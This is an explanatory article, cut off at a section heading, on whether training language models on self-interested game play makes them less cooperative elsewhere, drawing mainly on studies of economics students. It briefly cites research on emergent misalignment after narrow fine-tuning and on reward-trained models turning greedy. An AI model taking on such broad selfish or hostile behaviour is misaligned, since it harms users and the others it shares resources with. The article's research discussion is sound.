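# Does training an AI on textbook self-interest make it less cooperative elsewhere?

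## The games, the training methods and what "less cooperative elsewhere" can mean

Introductory courses in economics and game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose) usually start with a simple model of a person. This person picks whatever brings the highest expected payoff and puts no weight on what anybody else gets. Economists call this person *homo economicus*, and the assumption behind the model is textbook self-interest. Economists can use the model to predict behavior without living by it themselves. But since at least 1981, when Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames tested economics graduate students in a game about shared money, researchers have asked whether people who learn the model come to behave as it predicts.

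The question now also applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer can train a model to play games selfishly, or to give the selfish solution to textbook exercises, and then test it on different tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or filling in a personality questionnaire. If its behaviour on those tasks has changed, the effect of the training has spread.

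Companies already use language models as agents, meaning programs that act for someone with little supervision. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) cites agents that shop online and a Google protocol that lets agents from different organisations work together. Such agents will keep meeting social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. In one case that has already occurred, automated crawlers collecting training data for language models overwhelmed small code-hosting websites with traffic. A firm that trains a model to bargain hard over prices would want to know whether the model will also act selfishly when it uses a shared server.

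### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and many times

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of a prosecutor who separately tempts two prisoners to confess. The players, here called Ann and Ben, each choose to cooperate (the action that helps the pair) or to defect (the action that gives the player more at the other's expense) without seeing the other's choice. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

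| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her either way, so game theorists call it her dominant choice. She doesn't have to guess what Ben will do, or even know his payoffs. The same holds for Ben, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone.

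That argument covers a one-shot game, which the partners play only once. If Ann and Ben play repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before, and the length of the game matters. If they know which round is the last, the selfish choice is still to defect in every round. Both will defect in the last round, so cooperating in the round before it can't earn any goodwill, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) says that real people hardly behave this way. In long games of fixed length, they play much as they do in games with no known end, except in the last few rounds.

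When nobody knows which round is the last, cooperating can be in a player's textbook self-interest. Let δ be the probability that another round follows, and suppose Ben plays tit-for-tat, meaning he cooperates in the first round and then copies Ann's previous move. Tit-for-tat won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Because Ben responds only to Ann's last move, she needs to compare only three plans.

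| Ann's plan | Her payoffs, round by round | Expected total | Total if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3 … | 3 / (1 − δ) | 30 |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1 … | 5 + δ / (1 − δ) | 14 |
| Defect and cooperate in turn | 5, 0, 5, 0 … | 5 / (1 − δ²) | about 26 |

Ann does best by always cooperating when δ is above 2/3, which corresponds to a game that lasts more than three rounds on average. Between 1/4 and 2/3 she does best by taking turns, and below 1/4 by always defecting. Steady cooperation beats steady defection once δ is above 1/2, but taking turns beats both until δ reaches 2/3. Ann puts no weight on Ben's payoff. She cooperates because, given his strategy, defecting would lower her own.

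So textbook self-interest does not always mean defection, and the best strategy depends on the partner. Against someone who cooperates no matter what, Ann should defect in every round whatever δ is. When both players are selfish, the theory allows many outcomes. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if δ is high enough, but so are two players who always defect, and the folk theorem guarantees equilibria with every level of cooperation in between. What a model learns from training on "selfish play" can therefore depend on its partner. Piche and colleagues found that models rewarded for their own points became greedy when they played copies of themselves, but learned to cooperate with a partner that played something like tit-for-tat.

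### Four other games

Researchers mostly use a small set of standard games to test whether behaviour has changed beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* (Bartoš and Levely, 2023) describes the rules of each game and how a selfish player is predicted to act.

In a public goods game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by more than one but less than the number of players, then divides it equally among them. The group earns the most if everyone puts in everything, but a selfish player puts in nothing. The amount a player contributes measures their willingness to cooperate in a group.

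In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and chooses how much, if any, to give to a second player. A selfish dictator gives nothing. Because the second player can't respond, experimenters treat the gift as a measure of altruism.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive offer, so a selfish proposer offers the smallest amount possible. The offers that responders reject measure how much they dislike getting the smaller share.

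In the trust game, an investor can send money to a trustee. The experimenter typically triples the amount sent, and the trustee can then send some back. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish investor who foresees this sends nothing. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness.

People usually play less selfishly than the self-interest predictions. Most dictators give something, and in a worldwide survey of trust games that Bartoš and Levely cite, investors sent half their money on average and trustees returned about 37 percent of what they received. A model that gives nothing therefore behaves very differently from most people.

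Some of the games also measure players' motives more cleanly than others. A generous offer in the ultimatum game may come from altruism or from a selfish proposer's fear of rejection. The amount sent in the trust game depends partly on the investor's appetite for risk. The dictator game is the cleanest because it leaves no room for strategy, though a dictator may still give to comply with a norm. Language models are harder to test because they have probably read about all of these games, so Piche and colleagues removed the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" from their prompts and relabelled the two moves A and B.

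### How a language model gets its habits

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers used to calculate the probability of each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a stretch of text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model and keep adjusting the numbers so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. The resulting model can continue text in the manner of almost any writer, generous or greedy. It has also learned a lot of economics, including many explanations of why the rational prisoner confesses.

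Supervised fine-tuning comes afterwards. Developers write or collect example requests with the answers they want, and adjust the model until it imitates those answers. Teaching selfishness this way requires examples of selfish answers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) generated them from a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent values them) with every social and moral term set to zero. It used a second set of examples, generated with the moral term switched on, to train a moral counterpart. A forum post, *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, gives what it calls a simplified picture of what such imitation may do inside the model. In this picture, pretraining leaves the model able to write like rude Larry or like the more helpful Bob and Alice. Fine-tuning on helpful answers makes Bob and Alice more likely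 to appear, but it doesn't remove Larry.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times without being given answers. A rule scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score is the model's own points in a game and defecting earns more points, the model defects more and more, although no one showed it a selfish answer. Small changes to the scoring rule matter a great deal. When Piche and colleagues rewarded each player for the two players' combined points and left the rest of the procedure unchanged, the models cooperated fully with each other, but greedy opponents easily exploited them.

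Reinforcement learning and imitation may differ in how their effects spread to other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) trained versions of Qwen3-14B only on mathematics. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities. The experiment concerned skill rather than selfishness, so it's only a hint, but it is a reason to keep results from the two kinds of training separate.

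### Four things that could spread

If a model trained on self-interest behaves less cooperatively on a task it never saw in training, at least four different changes could explain it, and some are more worrying than others.

The mildest possibility is that the model has learned a strategy for similar games, such as "when a table of payoffs looks like this, choose the second action". In that case the change should fade as the tests look less like the training. It would be strong in a Prisoner's Dilemma with new labels, weaker in a public goods game, and absent when a user asks for help with a difficult colleague. Opponents with fixed strategies help to show what the model has learned. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models against several, including tit-for-tat and a player who always cooperates. In a long game against tit-for-tat,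 a model that has learned to look for the highest payoff will cooperate, while one that has only learned to defect will keep defecting and get a lower payoff.

Training might instead change beliefs about how others behave. Someone who has heard for months that rational people defect may come to expect defection and cooperate less out of caution, with no loss of goodwill. Researchers can test for this by asking people to predict their partner's move or, better, by removing the uncertainty. Frank, Gilovich and Regan, in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, asked students what they would do if they knew their partner was going to cooperate. Economics students still chose to defect more often than others, which pessimistic expectations alone can't explain. A change confined to beliefs should also affect how much an investor sends in the trust game, but not what a dictator gives or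 a trustee returns, because neither has to predict what the other player will do.

A third possibility is a change in the weight given to others' payoffs, which can be expressed in numbers. *Understanding Social Preferences* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) describes a player by how much the other's payoff counts when the player is ahead, how much it counts when the player is behind, and how the weight shifts if the other has behaved badly. If Ben has not behaved badly, Ann values an outcome at (1 − ρ) times her own payoff plus ρ times Ben's when she is ahead, with σ in place of ρ when she is behind. Under textbook self-interest, ρ and σ are both zero.

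With the payoffs above, if Ben is sure to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 to Ann and defecting is worth 5(1 − ρ), so she cooperates only if ρ is above 0.4. If he is sure to defect, cooperating is worth 5σ and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates only if σ is above 0.2. A player with ρ at 0.5 and σ at 0.1 will cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Many people play roughly this way.

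A lower weight shows up as less generosity where beliefs and strategy have no role, as in dictator gifts, the trustee's repayments and choices against a partner who is certain to cooperate. The arithmetic also shows why relying on any one game is risky. In the dictator game, Ben gains one coin for each coin Ann gives away, so on this model she gives only if ρ is above 0.5. Training that lowered ρ from 0.55 to 0.45 would end her gifts but not change her choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

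The broadest change would be in the model's general character. Some explanations of fine-tuning hold that it alters the model's persona, the character the model acts out, so that a model trained on enough selfish examples starts to write as a selfish person would. This idea draws heavily on emergent misalignment, the broad harmful or hostile behaviour that Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found in models after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer. Evidence for a change in character has to come from tasks with no payoffs to divide, such as advice to users, honesty, or attitudes to people in general. When Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, tested whether the effects of training on the Prisoner's Dilemma spread to other tasks, they included the dictator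 game, which bears on the weight given to others, and a questionnaire about narcissism, which comes closer to character. Even a questionnaire is imperfect evidence, since a model may choose the self-regarding answer because the questionnaire resembles the tests it was rewarded on.

These possibilities overlap. A model that had taken on a ruthless character would presumably also expect the worst of others, give less in the dictator game and defect in new games. A drop in dictator-game giving therefore fits more than one possibility, and telling them apart usually requires a task on which the model's behaviour did not change.

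### Computing the selfish answer and adopting it

A language model can know what a selfish player would do without adopting selfishness as a goal, just as a student can prove that defection is dominant and still split the bill evenly. A model that had adopted the goal would choose selfishly even when nobody had asked for the selfish answer.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models with no special training in games play 50-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves, using the payoffs in the table above. They measured how far play was from the Nash equilibrium on a scale from 0 (both always defect) to 2 (both always cooperate). When prompted only for a move, the three larger models scored 2.00 in every run. When told to reason step by step first, with the same payoffs, they averaged 0.00,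 0.29 and 0.44, and the third model's scores varied widely between runs. The models probably reasoned their way to the textbook solution and then played it, rather than becoming selfish because they were told to think.

Without reasoning, the models' cooperation seems to depend on the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect". It persisted when the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs, but disappeared when they replaced those labels with neutral ones. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the models are competent to play selfishly, but that their response to those words suppresses it. This is plausible for the famous game, but it fits less well with their other test, which used 48 games with random payoffs and neutral wording. The best of the four models came close to an equilibrium in 42 percent of those games, and the worst in none. Some of the models' apparent skill in the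 famous game may come from remembering its well-known answer.

Higher marks on game theory problems after selfish training are no evidence that a model's goals have changed, and a test is much weaker if its wording suggests the answer. If the prompt tells the model to maximise its payoff, the test measures how well it follows instructions. A prompt that says only that the model has ten coins and that there is another player comes closer to measuring what it does by default. If the training used the words "cooperate" and "defect", some of the tests should avoid them, because the model may have learned only a new reaction to those words.

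### Selection and indoctrination

When economics students cooperate less than others, there are two possible explanations. Less cooperative people may choose economics (selection), or studying economics may make people less cooperative (indoctrination). "Indoctrination" is the literature's term and implies no judgement of the teaching. Frank and colleagues point out that both could be true. A single comparison between economists and other people cannot separate the two effects, because the groups may have differed before the economists began their studies.

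This difficulty largely goes away with a language model, because the trainer chooses its training and the model cannot self-select as students do. The trainer can also copy the model, train one copy on selfish play, leave the other alone and give both the same tests, which no one can do with a student. It can still be unclear which part of the training caused any difference, since almost any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a little. A good experiment therefore needs a third copy that has had just as much training on games, but without the selfish answers. Researchers also lose the advantage of identical copies when they compare finished models from different companies, since those differ in their pretraining text, their size and all of their later training.

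## Comparisons of economics students with other people

In the simplest studies of people, researchers gave economics students and others the same task once and compared the results. Etzioni (2015) reviewed this literature in *The Moral Effects of Economic Teaching* and reported that most studies found economists more selfish. The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends a good deal on the task.

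### Three games for money

Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, tested the theory that people won't pay voluntarily for something they can enjoy free. They ran twelve versions of a public goods game by telephone and post, mostly with high school students. In the basic version, each player had 225 tokens and believed the group had eighty members. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, but in the common pot it earned the group about 2.2 cents, split eighty ways, so the contributor got back less than a thirtieth of a cent. The high school students still contributed 42 percent of their tokens on average, and in most of the other versions players contributed between 40 and 60 percent.

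The exception was a group of 32 first-semester graduate students in economics at the University of Wisconsin, who contributed 20 percent. They played the basic version with all the money doubled, so each would earn $4.50 if everyone kept everything and $9.90 if everyone contributed everything. The higher stakes probably don't explain the result, since 32 high school students playing for the same amounts contributed 47 percent. Marwell and Ames also asked seven experts, six of them economists, to predict what ordinary players would contribute. One economist declined to answer, and the other six experts guessed about 20 percent on average, which was much too low for nearly everyone except the economics students.

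When Marwell and Ames asked what a fair contribution would be, three-quarters of the players who weren't economics students said about half or more. Over a third of the economics students either wouldn't answer or gave answers too complicated to classify. But the comparison was loose, because the economics students were older than the other players and Marwell and Ames didn't report how many of the economics students were men.

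In *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?* (1991), Carter and Irons had students divide $10 in the ultimatum game. Economics majors came closer than other students to the prediction for selfish players in both roles, offering less as proposers and accepting smaller amounts as responders. However, the proposers had won their role by scoring higher in a word game. Frank and colleagues object that economics majors learn a theory in which pay reflects productivity, so they may have thought a high scorer deserved the larger share.

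Frank and colleagues had students play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The students met in threes and talked, then went to separate rooms and chose whether to cooperate or defect with each of the other two. If both players in a pair cooperated, they got $2 each, and if both defected, they got $1 each. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing. The experimenters added a random sum to each player's total so that nobody could work out what a partner had done. Over 267 games, economics majors defected in 60.4 percent of their choices and other students in 38.8 percent.

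Whether the students could make promises beforehand mattered even more. In the version where they could promise to cooperate, though nobody could enforce it, 28.6 percent of economics majors and 25.9 percent of other students defected. In the versions without promises, 71.8 percent and 47.3 percent did. A player with no regard for anyone else would have made the promise and broken it. Most of the economics majors cooperated, so a general indifference to other people doesn't explain how they differ from other students in this game.

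Some of the raw gap came from differences between the groups other than their major. After allowing for sex, year of study and the version of the game, Frank and colleagues estimated that economics majors were about 17 percentage points more likely to defect, though the data fit any gap from roughly 2 to 32 points. Being male added 24 points to the likelihood of defecting. If most of the Wisconsin economics students were men, as was usual in such programmes, sex alone could account for a good part of Marwell and Ames's result.

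The choice of comparison group can matter too. *Are economists rational, or just different?* compared American and Canadian students in a bargaining game and a Prisoner's Dilemma. Its results suggest that psychology students may be less selfish than students of other subjects, including economics. Comparing economics students only with psychology students could therefore make economics students look unusually selfish just because psychology students are unusually generous.

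### Students who know the game

*Indoctrination, Preselection or Culture?* (2017) objects to laboratory evidence because microeconomics courses analyse these games, so the way economics students play them may not indicate how they actually behave. A student who recognises a Prisoner's Dilemma from class may treat it as an exam question and give the dominant choice as the answer, much as a language model might repeat a solution from its training text.

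It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from economics students recognizing the game. Frank and colleagues explained the Prisoner's Dilemma at length to every group, and they recruited many of their students from courses that had it on the syllabus, so the economics students were not the only ones who knew the game. Still, a student can know the game without having learned to see one move as correct. When asked to explain their choices, 31 percent of the economics students referred only to features of the game, compared with 17 percent of the others. Recognition is a weaker explanation for Marwell and Ames's result, because only two of their 32 economics students could name the theory behind the experiment.

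Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) argue in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* that students outside economics may play more generously in front of an experimenter than they would behave in private, because they are more likely to see the considerate answer as the "right" one. Economics students may feel less embarrassed about taking the money. The paper also offers some evidence that students flatter themselves. At the start of a semester, students at George Washington University were asked how likely they would be to return a lost envelope containing $100. On average, they put their own chance of returning it at 68 percent and a stranger's at 25 percent.

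If economics students are merely more candid than other people, games and questionnaires will make them look more selfish than they are. Researchers can address this by observing people who don't know they're being watched, or at least by asking about something other than a game.

### Charity, lost letters and professional dues

Frank and colleagues mailed a questionnaire about charitable giving to 1,245 college professors in 23 disciplines and got 576 usable replies. Of the 75 economists, 9.3 percent gave nothing to any charity, compared with 1.1 percent of professors of education, business and nursing, and between 2.9 and 4.2 percent of professors in the other groups.

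The finding rests on seven economists who reported giving nothing to charity. The median economist gave slightly more than the median professor, though economists also earned more. When Frank and colleagues estimated incomes from salary data, they found that economists gave 91 percent of what professors with their incomes would be expected to give. Economists also reported slightly more volunteering than average and voted almost as often as everyone else. The giving, volunteering and voting figures are all self-reported, so they still depend on how candid respondents were. The difference in giving seems small and concentrated in the few who gave nothing.

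Yezer and colleagues observed behaviour directly by leaving unsealed, stamped and addressed envelopes in 64 advanced undergraduate classes, one to a class, just before the students arrived. Half of the classes were in economics, and the rest were mainly in psychology, political science and history. Each envelope held ten $1 bills and a handwritten note describing the money as repayment of a loan. Students in the economics classes returned 18 of 32 envelopes (56 percent), and students in the other classes returned 10 of 32 (31 percent). One more envelope came back from a class outside economics, but without the cash.

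Yezer and colleagues conclude that economics students are substantially more cooperative in real life, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 64 envelopes. They report the difference as significant at the 10 percent level, which is looser than the customary 5 percent, and it would have been half as large if four more of the economics letters had gone missing. They also didn't know who picked up each envelope, so they couldn't adjust for the finder's sex or age. Some finders may have come from the next class in the room, although that would tend to shrink the gap. The result is better evidence against a large deficit in everyday honesty among economics students than it is for greater honesty.

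Frey and Meier (2003) counted only two earlier studies that had gone beyond laboratory experiments, the lost-letter study and a study of professional dues. The American Economic Association based its dues on the income members reported, so members could save money by understating it. In *The American Economic Association Dues Structure*, Beil and Laband (1996) surveyed the members and found some cheating but substantial compliance. Political scientists had a similar arrangement. In *The American Political Science Association Dues Structure*, Beil and Laband found that nearly a quarter of them paid the lowest rate, although only 2 percent of a random sample of members reported an income that low.

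Laband and Beil (1999), in *Are Economists More Selfish Than Other 'Social' Scientists?*, compared economists with political scientists and sociologists and concluded that economists were significantly more honest than either group. A blog post by erasmuse, *Are Economists Selfish?* (2004), gives their figures.

| | Economists | Political scientists | Sociologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dues lost to cheating | 7% | 9% | 22% |
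| Share of members earning over $50,000 who underpaid | 33% | 26% | 50% |

Among high earners, then, economists cheated somewhat more often than political scientists. The associations also charged different amounts, so their members had different sums to gain by lying, and the ranking might not hold after adjusting for this. Even so, these professional economists had years of exposure to the self-interest model and an easy, nearly undetectable way to free-ride. If the model made people greedy in general, the effect should have shown up here.

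### Expecting selfishness and caring less

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) replied to the lost-letter study in the same issue of the journal, in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?* They conceded that field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous, but argued that economics training encourages the view that people are mainly self-interested, and that people who hold this view expect others to defect in social dilemmas. People who expect a partner to defect nearly always defect themselves, so, they said, the burden of proof lies with anyone who denies that the training inhibits cooperation.

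A questionnaire in their earlier paper supports the last step well. When told that their partner was certain to defect, 30 of 31 students in an advanced economics course said they would defect too, as did 36 of 41 students from outside economics. But the overall effect on behaviour could be tiny even if every step is true, because training might shift beliefs only a little, and those beliefs might shift expectations about a particular partner only a little. The argument also doesn't obviously apply to a lost letter, since someone who finds an envelope of cash doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do before posting it.

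Students can defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma because they expect others to be selfish or because they care less about others, and the two causes call for different remedies. Good evidence that other people cooperate should persuade a pessimistic student to cooperate, but not a student who doesn't care what happens to the partner, who might instead expect a larger payoff from defecting.

Gerlach (2017), in *The games economists play*, tried to measure the two separately with 165 students at a British university. Gerlach chose a game that the students were unlikely to have seen in class. A proposer receives £12 and offers some of it to a receiver. A judge, who starts with £7, sees the offer and can let it stand or give up £2 to divide the £12 differently. A selfish judge never intervenes, so a selfish proposer who foresees this offers nothing. Every student took all three roles, and Gerlach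 paid 21 randomly chosen students according to their decisions.

| | Economics (42 students) | Arts (60) | Sciences (63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | £2.83 | £4.75 | £4.79 |
| Offer expected from someone else | £2.88 | £4.21 | £3.98 |
| Offer considered fair | £5.06 | £5.27 | £5.32 |
| Mentioned fairness in explaining their offer | 48% | 67% | 59% |
| Overruled an offer they considered unfair | 16% | 48% | 60% |

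The gap in offers appeared even though the game was probably new to everyone, which counts against the idea that economics students were only reciting a solution. They could still have applied a general method from their courses. The gap also remained after Gerlach controlled for sex. Economics students had much the same idea of a fair offer as everyone else, and the difference in how often they mentioned fairness could easily have been chance in a sample of this size. But they expected worse behavior from others. Gerlach estimated how much offers would still differ if expectations were equal, and concluded that expectations accounted for about 53 percent of the gap.

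Gerlach's interpretation is that economics students share the norm of fair division but feel less bound by it because they think other people ignore it. This is plausible, but the estimate assumes that students' expectations of others shape their own offers. A student who already plans to offer £2 may instead assume that others would do the same. Gerlach asked about expectations before asking for offers, which makes this less likely, but students could have decided what to offer while reading the instructions.

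It is harder to explain the judges' behaviour by pessimism, because a judge has already seen the offer and has nothing to predict. Economics students in this role were still much less willing to pay £2 to correct a division they had called unfair. Gerlach suggests that people who expect others to break a norm are less inclined to enforce it. A simpler reading is that the economics students were less willing to spend their own money on somebody else's behalf.

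In Frank and colleagues' questionnaire, 58 percent of the economics students said they would defect if their partner was certain to cooperate, compared with 34 percent of the others. These were hypothetical answers from small groups, and some students may not have answered candidly. But together with the judges' decisions, they make it unlikely that low expectations of others fully explain the difference.

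### Why the gap doesn't identify its cause

A reliable gap between economics students and other people matters even if nobody can explain it. Gerlach points out that researchers run most experimental games on university students, especially economics students, so their results may understate how cooperative people in general are. But the gap alone doesn't show whether less cooperative people choose economics (selection) or studying economics makes people less cooperative (indoctrination).

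Frank and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by comparing students at different stages of their degrees. These are the defection rates in the versions of their Prisoner's Dilemma that didn't allow promises.

| | First two years | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% |
| Gap | 20.0 points | 29.8 points |

Students outside economics were more cooperative in the later years than in the first two, while economics majors hardly differed. Frank and colleagues read this as a sign that economics training holds back a rise in cooperation that other students go through. Even taken at face value, the figures show that the gap in the first two years was already two-thirds as large as the later one. Some of that early gap could be an effect of teaching, since those students had presumably taken some economics, but some of it could equally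 have existed before they enrolled. Carter and Irons found a gap among first-year students and concluded that economists are "born, not made."

The younger and older students were also different people. Gerlach notes that if the less selfish economics students drop out or change subject, those who remain will look more selfish even though nobody has changed. Such comparisons have had mixed results. Among the studies Etzioni reviews, Bjorn Frank and Gunther Schulze found younger and older economics students equally ready to take a bribe, whereas Marco Faravelli found advanced students less inclined than beginners to favour equal shares.

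For *Economics Students* (2021), Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde surveyed 600 students at the University of Granada, about a third of them in economics or business. Economics and business students were less likely than others to say that they worried more about people poorer than themselves than about their own finances, and this was already true in the first year. The two groups agreed in the first year on whether higher unemployment benefits make fewer people willing to work, but differed sharply in later years. Espín and colleagues infer that the selfish preferences come from the kind of people who enter these degrees, and the cynical beliefs from teaching.

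This explanation would reconcile the evidence, and it fits Gerlach's finding about expectations. But the textbooks used at Granada contain a standard answer to the question about benefits. Advanced students who agreed with it may only have learned that answer, without coming to expect worse behavior from a partner in a game or a stranger who finds a lost envelope.

The same difficulty applies to the evidence in economists' favour. Yezer and colleagues acknowledge that advanced economics courses may attract unusually studious and well-behaved students. If so, those students might have returned even more letters had they never studied economics, and the lost-letter result would not rule out a harmful effect of teaching. Separating the effect of teaching from that of selection requires measuring the same students before and after an economics course and comparing them with students who take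 a different course.

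## Studies that follow people through an economics course

Suppose a university asks the same students for a small donation before and after a term. Some take an economics course that term and the others study something else. These invented figures give the percentage of each group that donates.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| Other students | 50 | 49 | −1 |
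| Gap | 10 | 11 | +1 |

The economics students were already 10 points less likely to give before their first lecture, so the course can't have caused that part of the gap. Selection is the natural explanation. During the term their giving fell by 2 points, but it also fell by 1 point among students who took no economics, so the economics students would probably have lost about a point anyway. The remaining 1-point fall may be due to the course. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. Someone who looked only at the end of the term would see a gap of 11 points and might attribute all of it to the course.

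Researchers usually do the same sum with a regression, an equation fitted to every student's answers at once. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019), in *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, write it like this:

y_it = α_i + γ Post_t + β (Econ_i × Post_t) + u_it

Here y is what student i does at time t. α is that student's usual level, which accounts for every fixed difference between students, including whatever drew some of them to economics. Post is 0 before the course and 1 after it, Econ is 1 for economics students and 0 for everyone else, and u is noise. In the invented example, both γ, the change that all students share, and β, the effect of the course, are −1.

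The method works only if the economics students, without the course, would have changed as much as the other students did, and nobody can observe whether that is true. Suppose the other students spend the term on a subject that makes people more generous, and their giving rises from 50 to 52 while the economics students stay at 40. Then β is −2, although no economics student has changed. The starting gap also doesn't measure only selection, since some students have already had economics lessons at school.

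### Two economics classes and an astronomy class

Frank and colleagues asked Cornell University students in two introductory microeconomics classes and an introductory astronomy class the same four questions in the first week of classes in September and the last week in December. The questions were about two situations. In one, a small business receives ten computers but a bill for only nine. In the other, someone finds a lost envelope containing $100 and the owner's name and address. For each situation, the students estimated how likely another person was to do the honest thing and how likely they were to do it themselves. Frank and colleagues counted students as "less honest" on a question if their estimate had fallen by December.

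Of the two economics instructors, Instructor A worked on game theory and industrial organization (the study of how firms compete), and emphasized in lectures the Prisoner's Dilemma and how the need to survive often works against cooperation. Instructor B specialized in the economic development of Maoist China and gave such material less emphasis, though the class still used a mainstream textbook. As Frank and colleagues expected, more students moved toward less honest answers in A's class than in B's. The astronomy class had the fewest students who did so.

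That is the order one would expect if the self-interest model were making students less honest, and the two economics classes had given almost the same average answers in September. But the three classes had three different teachers, and the model is only one of many things that differed between them. An unusually cynical lecturer might have produced the same result without teaching any game theory. The scoring also counts a student who went from 90 percent to 80 the same as one who went from 90 to 10. And the comparison leaves out how many students in each class moved toward more honest answers, which matters because a class that answered less consistently would show more movement in both directions.

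Half of the questions were about other people. A student who now thinks a stranger is less likely to return the $100 has become more pessimistic, not necessarily less honest. The other half were about what the student would do in an imaginary case. Conversable Economist's *Maybe studying economics does not make you selfish* (2024) points out that a course may only make students more candid about that. Frank and colleagues considered their evidence about training clearly less compelling than their evidence that economists differ from other people.

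### Donations at Zurich

Data on real payments don't depend on how candid students are. Frey and Meier, in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, used records from the University of Zurich, where students renewing their registration each semester can tick a box to give to either of two funds. One fund lends money to needy students, and the contribution is 7 francs (about $4.20 at the time). The other supports foreign students, and the contribution is 5 francs (about $3). The records covered 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters, starting in the winter of 1998–99. The table shows how often students gave to at least one fund.

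| | Economics and business students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| First decision, before any lectures | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| Basic stage (about the first two years) | 67.2% | 71.1% |
| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% |
| Doctoral studies | 61.3% | 60.6% |

The top row is strong evidence of selection, because new students make that decision before attending any lectures. After adjusting for age, sex, nationality and schooling, Frey and Meier estimated that economics students were about 3 points less likely to give. Students from high schools with an economic orientation were also about 4 points less likely to give, which could reflect either what they had learned or the sort of people who choose such schools.

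The gap of almost 14 points in the main stage may partly reflect selection, because students reach that stage only by passing an exam, which many fail, and then choose between political economics (what American universities simply call economics) and business economics. The business students gave in 54 percent of their main-stage decisions and the political economists in 66 percent. Frey and Meier could also check how some of these students had behaved in the basic stage, before they chose. There, 61 percent of the future business students had given, compared with 73 percent of the future political economists. So most of the difference between the two groups existed before the specialized teaching began. The political economists, who study the theory most intensively, had started out at least as generous as students in other subjects.

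Both groups gave about 7 points less in the main stage than in the basic stage, while other students gave about 1 point less. The two stages didn't include all the same people, so Frey and Meier also compared each student's own decisions over time. This comparison could use only the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once. Among them, an extra semester of economics made no statistically detectable difference.

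This does not prove that the effect is zero. For a student with an even chance of giving, the published estimate implies that eight semesters of economics would lower that chance from 50 percent to about 45, but the margin of error allows anything from a fall to 34 percent to a rise to 57. Most students never changed their decision, so the effect on the whole student body would be smaller.

One result in the same analysis fits the indoctrination hypothesis better than Frey and Meier allow. Students outside economics became more willing to give after their first decision, while economics students did not. Frey and Meier treat this as a quirk of first decisions, but in a difference-in-differences comparison it counts as a relative decline among economics students, and it happened in their first months of study. An alternative explanation is that people give more once they have met their fellow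 students, and that this may happen less among economics students for reasons unrelated to the lectures. Also, when all students are included, the gap shrank slightly during the basic stage, from 4.7 points at the first decision to 3.9 overall. The result is therefore weak evidence, but it suggests that any effect is most likely to be found at the beginning of an economics education.

Frey and Meier's other comparisons make it harder to single out economics. Relative to arts students, veterinary students became 8 points less likely to give when they entered the main stage, and business students 7.5 points less likely. Veterinary students presumably aren't taught to model people as self-interested. In Frey and Meier's anonymous survey at the same university, which had 2,321 usable replies, economics students were more critical of the two funds and further to the right politically, and students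 with those views gave less. Some students who left the boxes empty may therefore have disapproved of the funds rather than been indifferent to needy students.

### Donations at Washington

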